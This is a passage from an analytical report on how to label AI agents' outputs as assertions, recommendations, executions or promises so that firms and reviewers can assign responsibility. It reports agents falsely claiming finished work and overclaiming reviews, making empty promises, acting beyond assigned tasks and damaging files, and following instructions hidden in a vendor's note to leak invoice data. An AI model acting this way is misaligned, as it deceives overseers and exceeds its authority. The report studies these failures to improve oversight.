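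Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, watched his secretary type a few lines to it and then ask him to leave the room. He concluded that the program had induced delusional thinking. Mallory suggests that she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries at a character's death.

Make-believe can also carry real information. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites the listener to imagine a boot to learn where the town is. Similarly, although "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false on this account, a friend can still learn from it when to arrive. How far to trust the information depends on how the system works and what data it uses.

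Fictionalism describes a person asking Siri about films better than a supplier reading its e-mail. The supplier may think an employee wrote the message, in which case it is not playing a game of make-believe, and Mallory accepts that people who mistake a bot for a person are wrong. Even a supplier that knows it is dealing with software may ship $5,400 of goods because of the message. Fictionalism may explain how the supplier understood the words, but it doesn't settle who should compensate the supplier.

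### Löhr's responsibility gap

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that proxy accounts overlook who owes what to whom. A careless driver who causes a crash answers to the community as well as to the victim. The duty that comes with a statement normally runs from one speaker to one hearer. If finance never approved the order, the supplier can demand an explanation, but a passer-by can't. The argument then has five steps:

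1. Statements and promises normally create duties to a particular hearer.
2. People can describe what chatbots do only in terms of stating, promising and so on, so they can't avoid ascribing such duties.
3. The company behind a chatbot doesn't owe these duties for most of its statements, because it can't predict or control what a system that keeps learning will write.
4. The chatbot itself doesn't seem capable of owing anything.
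5. A hearer who receives a false statement therefore looks for someone who owes an answer and finds nobody.

Löhr illustrates this with an imaginary future version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, whose manual warns that the assistant may take a year to learn its owner's habits. If Alexa wrongly reports that the sun is shining, Amazon can reply that the product isn't defective and still has to learn. Löhr accepts the proxy account for purchases. If the owner orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. For the other cases, he thinks we must either widen the idea of responsibility to cover chatbots or deny that they speak at all. He prefers to widen it.

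The best defence of proxy accounts is to reject step 3 when an agent speaks for an organisation. A duty to a particular hearer need not fall on whoever produced the words. When a clerk writes to the supplier, the firm owes a true account to the supplier, not to the public at large. The firm can have this duty without predicting each sentence. People who guarantee a friend's debt take responsibility for something they can't control, and some philosophers describe assertion as a kind of guarantee.

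Alexa's manual also addresses the device's owner, who bought it and accepted the warning, whereas the supplier has accepted no such warning. The firm may be unable to explain why the model wrote the sentence, but it can look up whether finance approved the order, which is mainly what the supplier wants to know. Jülich (2026) proposes in *Upholding Epistemic Agency* that AI outputs be made answerable to grounds that people can challenge, not just to the model's confidence. A firm that stored the approval record with the claim could answer such a challenge quickly.

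The reply is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot that talks about the weather, because nobody has put it forward to speak for them. Löhr's gap may well exist in that case. When an organisation uses a chatbot to deal with the public, a tribunal can assign responsibility without deciding whether the chatbot itself can vouch for a claim, as a Canadian tribunal did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

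### Who asserted that finance approved the order?

The table applies each account to the message the supplier received. Some entries are extrapolations, because most of these philosophers were writing about chatbots talking with their users.

| Account | Who asserted it | Who owes the supplier an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brandom | Whoever must defend or withdraw it, most plausibly the firm | The same party |
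| Williamson | The agent, if the knowledge rule applies to it | The rule alone doesn't determine this |
| Stalnaker | The agent, if it can take part in a conversation | The model doesn't cover this |
| Butlin and Viebahn | Not the agent, but possibly the firm by proxy | The firm, if this is a proxy assertion |
| Almotahari | Not the agent, which can't give its word | Left open |
| Williams and Bayne | The agent, in part | Left open |
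| Nickel | The firm, if law or convention assigns it the agent's speech | The firm in that case, otherwise perhaps nobody |
| Green and Michel | The firm, if it endorses the agent's messages | The firm |
| Mallory | Nobody literally, only a character in make-believe | Left open |
| Löhr | Probably the agent | The agent, on a wider idea of responsibility, though the firm still answers for the purchase |

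The accounts disagree much more about the agent's role than about the firm's. None rules out that the firm answers to the supplier, and several point to the firm directly. A developer can therefore label the message an assertion without deciding whether software can assert, as long as the record also names the party who vouches for it. Without that name, the supplier would know that someone vouches for the approval but not whom to ask.

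### The same words in a scratchpad, a draft and a message with a warning

If the agent writes "finance has approved this order" only in its private scratchpad, the working text it produces before it acts, the supplier never sees it, so nobody has a claim against the firm. Austin thought that many speech acts need a hearer who understands them. The encyclopedia notes that asserting may be an exception, since someone can assert that the station is closed after the listener has left the room.

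A stronger reason to doubt that the scratchpad contains an assertion is that the agent may only be entertaining the approval as a possibility, as in "if finance has approved this order, I can ask for delivery on Friday". Gottlob Frege distinguished entertaining a thought from judging it to be true. An investigator who quoted only "finance has approved this order" would attribute to the agent a claim it never made. The scratchpad is still useful evidence. If the words appear there with no lookup before them, the agent probably made the approval up.

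If the agent instead drafts an e-mail for the manager to send, the usual roles in proxy speech change places. The software supplies the script, and a person speaks. The manager who sends the message asserts that finance approved the order, either personally or for the firm, and owes the supplier an answer. It would be a poor excuse that the agent wrote it, since the manager could have checked. (A signature can add further duties, depending on what the signer certifies.)

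It is less clear whether the agent vouches to the manager for the claims in a draft. A draft can suggest wording and leave the manager to fill in the facts, or it can imply that the agent has checked them. The manager can't tell which from the sentence alone. The agent could make the difference clear by adding a few words to mark the approval as unverified.

In the remaining case, the agent sends the message itself under a notice that "AI-generated messages may contain errors". Speakers often weaken an assertion with "I think" or "probably", which reduces their responsibility for the claim. A general notice is less precise because it applies equally to the price, the delivery address and the approval, so the supplier can't tell which of them to check. A specific statement such as "I have not been able to confirm finance's approval" would be far more useful.

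Even a guess commits the speaker to having some grounds, so the notice wouldn't excuse an approval that the agent invented. How much support a claim needs may depend on what is at stake. In the encyclopedia's example, a cook half remembers making a curry without cheese. Saying "there is no cheese in this curry" may be fine to a friend who mildly dislikes cheese, but not to one with a deadly allergy. Similarly, a notice that seems adequate for small talk could fall short for a message that releases goods on credit. On a commitment theory, the supplier can still ask how the firm knows, and the firm must then give its grounds or withdraw the claim.

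## Recommendation: when advice counts as the decision

An output is a recommendation if it proposes an action and someone else is free and able to decide otherwise. The wording usually shows whether an output proposes an action, but whether the decision is still open depends on the person who receives it. That person is free to decide otherwise if they have the authority to refuse and nobody will penalise them for refusing, and able to if they have the information, time and skill to judge the proposal.

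The purchasing agent advised its manager to order 450 units and then placed the order itself. If it waited for an answer, the advice was a recommendation. If it ordered a second after sending the advice, the manager had no chance to decide, and the message only announced the order. The wording would be the same in both cases, so an investigator would have to check the timing.

A prediction such as "the stock will run out in 8 days" doesn't propose an action, although it may make the next step obvious. An instruction does propose one, but the recipient isn't free to refuse it, as when the agent writes "order 450 units" to a clerk whose job is to carry out its messages. A default takes effect unless someone stops it, as in "I will order 450 units at 5 p.m. unless you object". A manager on a flight until six can't object, so the order goes through without anyone having decided on it. It seems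 better to treat a default as an execution with a period for cancelling.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, supplies banks with scores that predict how likely a person is to repay a loan. After a lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions. In effect, it claimed that the banks were free and able to depart from its scores.

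The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) did not accept that this settled the matter. The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the reasoning ran:

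1. "Decision" has a broad meaning in the GDPR, broad enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores by automated profiling.
3. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", so the score significantly affected the applicant.
4. Where a score plays a "determining role" in lending, producing the score is therefore itself a decision.

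The judges also worried that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation of its logic, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might owe her one but generally couldn't give it, since it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

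The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders' behaviour (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The same score might not count as a decision for a lender that often departs from it, so SCHUFA's legal position depends partly on conduct it doesn't control. In form, the score is only a prediction and doesn't propose refusing anyone.

A high rate of agreement can also have an innocent explanation, because a careful reviewer who receives good advice will usually follow it. This matters a great deal to a reviewer accused of approving things unread, but little to OQ, who needs an explanation from whoever has one. Article 22 protects individuals and wouldn't cover an order for warehouse stock, but an investigator could likewise ask how often the manager changes or rejects the agent's advice.

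### Clinical advice that a doctor can check

American law approaches the problem from the design of the software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the exemption in guidance that it revised twice in January 2026. The latest version, from the FDA (2026), appeared on January 29. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

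1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests on samples, or signals and patterns such as heart traces.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
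4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations and not rely primarily on them.

The third criterion excludes software that issues a "directive" or is meant to replace the professional's judgement. The fourth concerns whether the professional can disagree. The FDA recommends telling professionals, in plain language, what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how its developers built and tested it, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. It also warns against information overload and advises putting the most relevant facts first.

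The FDA also thinks software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the advice. In one of its examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems can escape enforcement, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't.

Software previously had to offer a list of treatments to be exempt from the FDA's device rules, as Hooper Lundy explains. The FDA now won't enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This seems reasonable, since a doctor can reject a single proposal. A list might even mislead if all but one of its entries were obviously unsuitable.

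These criteria concern what the software is for, whereas the SCHUFA ruling depended on what banks did with the score. As the criteria are worded, exempt software would not become a device just because a hospital's doctors accept every suggestion without reading it.

### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. It includes following wrong advice and failing to act because the system didn't prompt the user.

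Some of the largest effects come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When suggestions were wrong rather than correct, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers simulated the AI and chose its error rate, so these figures don't carry over directly to clinics.

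*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with a real but now old model, ChatGPT-4o. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and the other half received advice without errors. Average accuracy was 73.3% in the group given errors and 84.9% in the other group. Consulting the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Because the comparison group received good advice rather than none, the gap in accuracy combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

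Other studies found much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and abandoned a wrong judgement for a correct suggestion in 29. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the rate among wrong suggestions must have been higher. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but not more frequent. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), automation bias appeared in 9.0% of a sample of the public and 3.9% of cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

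Part of the variation probably comes from who the participants are and what they have at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when paid online workers judged matters they had no stake in. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work.

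Some evidence from practice is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't, and a classifier could barely distinguish the two sets. The doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but the comparison doesn't show how they would have handled a serious error in one.

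### Approving an agent's requests

When an agent asks permission to run a command, it proposes an action and waits, so the request is a recommendation if the user can judge it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and commands run that way aren't recommendations.

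A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users have stopped reading. Let *p* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *u* the share of dangerous requests the user approves, and *b* the share of harmless ones the user approves. The overall approval rate is:

A = *pu* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous and the user approves 98% of harmless requests. A user who stops every dangerous request has an overall approval rate of 97.0%, while one who can't tell dangerous requests from harmless ones has a rate of 98.0%. To distinguish them, someone has to measure *u* directly by planting dangerous requests.

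Anthropic had a research vendor test whether people would refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, which approves or blocks commands without asking the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

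The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated check. Even so, the decline within a session is hard to explain unless repeated prompts wear down attention. Anthropic's users also reject 39% of the plans its agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections are probably requests for changes, but they suggest that people will disagree with an agent when the proposal is large enough to be worth reading.

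A reviewer may also pay attention and still lack the facts. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless. Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions:

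| What the prompt showed | Approval of unsafe requests | Approval of harmless requests | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original restrictions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

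Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether reorganising that information helped further, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Uninformative prompts also do damage outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

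Some approvals of unrequested actions may be genuine decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve every action blocked those 7 actions 59.6% of the time. Their approval rates ranged from 88% for phoning the airport to confirm a flight to 21% for posting publicly that the user was travelling. They seem to have read the prompts and welcomed some of the agent's ideas.

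Another group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance about when the agent could act, but mostly chose "ask". In that group, 148 of the unrequested actions went ahead, 133 of them with a human approval on record. An auditor who counted approvals would conclude that people had authorised 90% of these actions, but couldn't tell which ones people had approved without considering them.

### Whether the label shifts the blame

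Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* treats Anthropic's approval figures as an admission that human oversight isn't working as designed. The figures also support an objection to labelling outputs as recommendations. A person deserves blame for a decision only if they had a fair chance to decide otherwise. Someone who answers hundreds of prompts a day, many of which hide the command's effect, often has no such chance. But if the log records every command as a recommendation that a named person approved, the firm and the software's vendor can both point to that person when something goes wrong. SCHUFA used the same defence, but it pointed to a bank, which can defend itself better than a junior employee can.

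Still, the label at least records who was meant to decide. Without it, an investigator may not know whether the manager was supposed to approve the order or only to hear about it afterwards. The label also gives the investigator a claim to test. SCHUFA said its clients decided, and the courts could compare that with how often a low score led to a refusal. If the firm says its manager decides on orders, anyone with the records can check whether the manager ever turns one down.

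I would put more weight on the reply, but it supports a narrower use of the label than a firm may want. A label that records who was meant to decide is not evidence that they did. If the firm wants the manager to bear the blame, it should have to show that the manager had a real chance to refuse. Otherwise the firm has a strong incentive to label as many outputs as possible "recommendation", which is one reason to be careful about who assigns the labels.

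### What a record of review must hold

The record should identify the reviewer and show that they had the authority to refuse. It also needs evidence about the review itself:

| What to record | For the order of 450 units | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | The price, the $5,400 total, the $5,000 limit and the sales figures behind the forecast | The facts may be on the screen but buried in a long log |
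| How long they had | The time from display to answer, and any deadline | An open window doesn't prove that anyone read it |
| Which alternatives they had | Order 416 units, try another supplier, wait, or refuse | The other options may be obviously bad |
| How often they refuse | Refusals of similar orders, counted separately from routine requests | A good agent gives few reasons to refuse |

The record must also tie the approval to the exact action. If the manager approves 450 units at $12 and the price rises before the agent orders, the approval no longer covers the purchase. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking again whenever the details change after review. A signature might help prove who approved what, but it wouldn't show that the signer had time to read what they signed.

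The form of the prompt determines which alternatives the user can choose. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) distinguishes prompts that offer only "allow" or "deny" from those that let the user attach comments or changes. With only two buttons, a manager who wants 416 units must either refuse an order the warehouse needs or approve one that exceeds the limit. The record should therefore include the options the manager was shown as well as the answer.

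Refusal rates are most informative when some of the requests are known to be bad. The firm could occasionally plant an order for 4,500 units, with a safeguard to stop it from reaching the supplier, and see whether the manager notices. One success would prove little, because a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of bad requests, like Anthropic's testers, still has about a 52% chance of catching at least one of five.

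## Execution, promises and reports of finished work

An execution changes something outside the conversation, such as what the firm owes. An output is an execution if it would have this effect even if the agent stopped right afterwards and nobody made another decision. Once the purchasing agent has placed its order, the supplier has 450 units to deliver, whereas nothing has changed if the agent has only advised its manager to order them.

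Taken literally, the test would cover almost everything, because even a lookup adds a line to some server's log. The designers of the web met the same problem with HTTP, the rules by which browsers and servers exchange requests. They called a request "safe" if it only retrieves something. Under the early version of the standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, a server may still produce side effects, but users aren't accountable for effects they didn't request. Holtman (1998), in *The Safe Response Header Field*, defines "unsafe" requests as causing "side effects for which the user will be held accountable". The same limit works for agents. The order counts because someone asked for it and the firm will be held to it, and the log entry meets neither condition.

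### Text that acts and tool calls that don't

It is tempting to treat tool calls as actions and everything else as talk, since logs already separate the two. But either kind of output can change something or leave everything as it was:

| | Changes something outside | Changes nothing outside |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "We accept your quote", sent to the supplier | "The stock will last 8 days", told to the manager |
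| Tool call | Paying an invoice | Querying the stock database |

If the agent negotiates in a chat window on the supplier's website, its acceptance may be an ordinary reply with no tool call at all. A firm that requires approval for every tool call would then interrupt the agent whenever it checks the stock, and miss the acceptance. (Whether the words create a contract is a question of law.)

The message "Finance has approved this order" is an assertion but not an execution, even though it may lead the supplier to ship the goods. The goods leave only because somebody at the supplier believes the message and decides to release them. If the supplier's software released goods automatically on receiving an approval message, the same message would also be an execution.

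### Drafts, dry runs and other borderline cases

Saving a draft e-mail isn't an execution as far as the supplier is concerned, because nothing changes for the supplier until someone sends it. But if the mail program sends everything in the folder at 5 p.m., saving the draft counts as an execution, because the e-mail will go out unless the manager objects.

In a dry run, a program reports what it would do without doing it. "The program reported a total of $5,400" is an observation, and "the real order will go through" is a derivation from it. Neither is an execution as long as the program takes no real action. But if its developer forgot to turn off the confirmation e-mail, the supplier will receive an order that the firm meant only as a test.

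A change that someone can undo is still an execution. Cancelling the order takes another action, and the supplier may have started packing by then. But people tend to discount such changes. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of tools that let agents do damage, included a human audit of 60 tools. All five disagreements about whether a tool was destructive concerned actions that the annotators judged reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Leaving such actions out would cut the study's count of destructive tools by about 12%. It would be more useful to record separately whether someone can undo the change, and until when, so that a manager who reads "cancellable until 5 p.m." knows how fast to react.

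Paid queries are harder to classify. Suppose a credit agency charges $2 each time the agent looks up a supplier. thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* quotes the HTTP standard, which counts a click on an advertisement as safe even though it often charges an advertising account. But the person who clicks didn't ask for that charge and doesn't pay it, whereas the firm agreed to the price of the credit check and pays it. The lookup is probably best labelled both an observation and an execution. A single lookup hardly matters, but an agent stuck in a loop could make 3,000 and spend $6,000, more than the order for the warehouse.

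Finally, the agent might tell a second agent to place the order. If the second agent always obeys, the instruction is an execution, just as pressing a button would be. If the second agent can refuse, or has to ask the manager, the instruction is only a request, and any execution comes later. The first agent may not know which applies, so the record should link the instruction to any order that follows. Otherwise, an investigator may find the instruction in one log and the order in another, with nothing to connect them.

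### Read-only and destructive hints

Some software already marks which tools can change things. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. A server offers the tools, and a client, the program that runs the agent, calls them. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains four hints that a server can attach to a tool:

| Hint | What it tells the client | Assumed if missing |
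|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | It may change things |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something, as opposed to only adding | They can |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether the client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments | It can't |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside entities | It does |

Clients mostly use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A client might run a read-only tool without asking and show a warning before a destructive one.

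The read-only hint, like the read-only mark in Anthropic's kit, separates lookups from changes but does not distinguish one e-mail from another. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, gives the example of a server with one tool that creates a shopping basket and another that adds items to it. Neither tool is read-only, because both change what the server stores, even though neither makes a purchase.

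"Destructive" is also narrower than "consequential". The blog advises developers to mark additive operations as non-destructive, and placing an order adds a record without deleting one. A developer could therefore correctly mark the ordering tool as non-destructive, even though it can make a $5,400 purchase. The repeat hint would be more informative, because calling the tool twice would buy 900 units instead of 450.

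The larger difficulty is that the server's developer writes the hints. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. During discussion of the original proposal, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust, and Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all hints from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling every field a hint and letting clients decide how much weight to give it. The July specification still requires clients to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the project's documentation for C# programmers, goes further and states that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on hints from untrusted servers.

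Even servers that describe their tools accurately often supply little information. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) recorded the hints on 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry in July 2026. A destructive hint was present on 65.8% of them, but usually alongside a read-only hint that made it irrelevant. The destructive hint was relevant for only 12.9% of tools, and 3.1% declared a destructive operation.

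A firm that needs certainty can enforce the limit instead. If the agent's database account has read-only access, its queries can't change the stock records, regardless of the hint. The blog recommends controls of this kind, such as sandboxes and network restrictions, for anything that must be guaranteed.

### Why promises need a class of their own

A promise such as "we will pay within 30 days" fits none of the four labels, although it is partly an execution if it changes what the firm owes. An investigator can check an observation or a payment as soon as the agent makes it, but a promise stays open until the firm keeps it, breaks it or is released from it. Until then, someone needs to know who owes what to whom and by when.

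*Empty Commitments* represents a commitment with six parts, a notation it adapts from earlier research on communicating software agents:

c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

The debtor x owes the creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless ρ releases the debtor. Applied to the purchasing agent's promise, this gives:

| Part | In the promise to pay | What the sentence leaves open |
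|---|---|---|
| Debtor (x) | The firm | "We" doesn't name a company or department |
| Creditor (y) | The supplier | Nothing, if the message has one recipient |
| Condition (φ) | The supplier has delivered the goods, or has sent an invoice | Which of these it is |
| Action (α) | Pay $5,400 | The amount, unless the order states it |
| Release (ρ) | The supplier cancels the order or waives the debt | Everything |
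| Time window (δ) | 30 days | The day the count starts |

Whether the firm has broken its promise can depend on the gaps. Suppose it orders on 1 December, receives the goods on 11 December and gets the invoice on 15 December. The 30 days end on 31 December, 10 January or 14 January, depending on where they start. A payment on 5 January is late only if they start from the order. An agent that had to fill in the six parts before sending the message would have to settle the start date, or at least notice that it was unclear. The firm could then also search for every promise due in a given week, which it can't easily do with sentences in e-mails.

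### Promises that an agent cannot keep

Whether an agent has any means of keeping a promise is clear when it makes the promise, before anyone knows whether the promise will be kept. *Empty Commitments* calls a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry it out. For example, "I'll remind you tomorrow" is empty if it comes from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it. "Once you send the file, I'll review it" isn't empty, because the user's next message will start the chatbot again.

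The paper distinguishes three ways for a promise to be empty, and a promise can fail in more than one of them:

| Failure | What is missing | Example from the paper | For the promise to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Any tool that performs the action | "I'll email you the summary", with no e-mail tool | The agent has no access to the payment system |
| Temporal | A way to act at the promised time | "I'll remind you tomorrow", with no scheduler | The agent can pay today, but nothing will start it again in 30 days |
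| Agentive | A way to make someone else act | "A colleague will call you back", with no way to alert one | The accounts department pays, and the agent can't send it a request |

When the agent does have a suitable tool, the paper applies an anchoring test. A promise is anchored if the agent calls a tool that can fulfill it during the same turn, which ends when the agent hands control back to the user. "I'll remind you at 9 am" is anchored if the agent also creates a reminder, and unanchored if it only writes the sentence. The test doesn't check whether the details of the tool call match the promise, so a reminder for the wrong day would pass.

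The definition suits a personal assistant better than an agent that speaks for a firm. If the accounts department pays every valid invoice within 30 days, the supplier will get its money even though the agent itself can do nothing to make that happen. A developer who used the test for a purchasing agent would need to count the firm's standing procedures among the ways to keep a promise.

#### Failure rates in five setups

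The paper measured how often models make such promises using 293 requests for a later action, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". Four small open-weight models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, answered them in five setups. In one version, only the list of tools indicated the models' limits. In the other, the instructions also stated facts such as "You cannot act between messages". A response failed if it contained an empty promise, an unanchored promise or a false action claim, which reports something as done when no tool call did it ("Done! Reminder set for 9 am"). The table gives the results for a general-purpose assistant.

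| What the assistant had | Failures, limits not stated | Failures, limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% | 25.0% |
| Basic tools such as a clock and calculator | 32.8% | 19.5% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% | 14.7% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% | 22.6% |
| Basic tools and tickets to a human team | 23.7% | 15.4% |

Of the 45.9%, empty promises made up 37.2 percentage points and false action claims 8.7. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of responses in the same condition, with no tools and no limits stated. It mostly told users that it couldn't do what they asked, and it made no false action claims in its 5,860 responses. But GPT-6.1 Sol also judged every response, including its own, and it ran with different settings. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, although bias towards its own responses would have to be very large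 to explain all of it.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of requests. Just over half came from templates, which supplied nearly all the requests to remember something for next time. Without tools, the small models failed on 82% of those and on 26.2% of requests taken from real voice-assistant commands. Both figures average the general-purpose assistant with a customer-support version. In a sample of chats from 2023–24, the paper estimates that there were only about 0.4 empty promises per 1,000 replies, because few users asked for anything to happen later.

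The customer-support version failed less often overall, in 30.6% of responses compared with 45.9% for the general-purpose assistant. But without tools, 27.3% of its promises were that a colleague or team would act, compared with 1.3% of the general-purpose assistant's. A purchasing agent also speaks for an organisation, so its developers should probably watch most closely for promises made on behalf of other departments.

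#### Three fixes and their cost

The paper tried three remedies. The cheapest was to state the facts about the agent's limits, as in the table above. Another was to add instructions, such as never to promise a later action without scheduling it. The most elaborate was to check each reply automatically and have the model rewrite any that failed. Each can make a model too cautious, so the paper also measured over-refusal, the share of requests the agent could have served but declined. Changes are in percentage points:

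| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusal with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the limits | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Add instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Over-refusal can't occur in the setup with no tools, because the agent couldn't have served any of the requests. Checking and rewriting replies looks best, although over-refusal rose by 5.0 points in the setup with a memory, and the same checker both chose which replies to rewrite and scored the results. None of the fixes got the models to use the scheduler more reliably. Rewriting removed unanchored promises by deleting them, so the user gets an honest answer but still no reminder.

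#### How well people and software agree on what a promise is

A label for promises is useful only if different readers apply it to the same sentences. Two people labelled the same 100 responses using written instructions and agreed almost completely on the outcome, with a kappa of 0.94. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The automatic checker agreed less well with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.70 over 400 labels. It caught 92% of the failures that people found, but only 69% of the responses it marked as failures were actual failures. Removing every false alarm, without adding the failures it missed, lowers the failure rate from 45.9% to 31.5%.

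The checker's promise detector did much worse against existing labels from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. DailyDialog labels some utterances as commissives, the class that includes promises. On 300 utterances, half of them labeled commissive, kappa was 0.10. The detector found only 20% of the labeled commissives, though 67% of the utterances it flagged had that label. *Empty Commitments* explains that DailyDialog's class also covers accepting or declining an offer and actions within the conversation, while the detector looks only for promises of action after the turn ends.

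That explanation fits the figures, since a narrower definition would produce many misses and fewer false alarms. Two firms could therefore both label outputs "promise" and mean different things. "We accept your quote" would be commissive under DailyDialog's scheme, but the detector would probably not flag it, and under the definitions in this report it is mainly an execution. A standard label would need a published definition with worked examples, like the one the two annotators had.

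### Reports of finished work

A false action claim is an assertion about an execution that never happened. If the purchasing agent writes "payment sent" without paying, labelling the sentence "execution" would make the error worse, because the record would then show a payment that was never made. The sentence needs the label "assertion" and a link to the tool call that made the payment. If there is no such call, a program can detect the missing link.

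Larger models also misreport their work when the task is long. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models collections of files to review, such as the code of a payments service before its release, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. Even a single line unique to a file was enough to count it as opened, yet agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted the gap in the rest.

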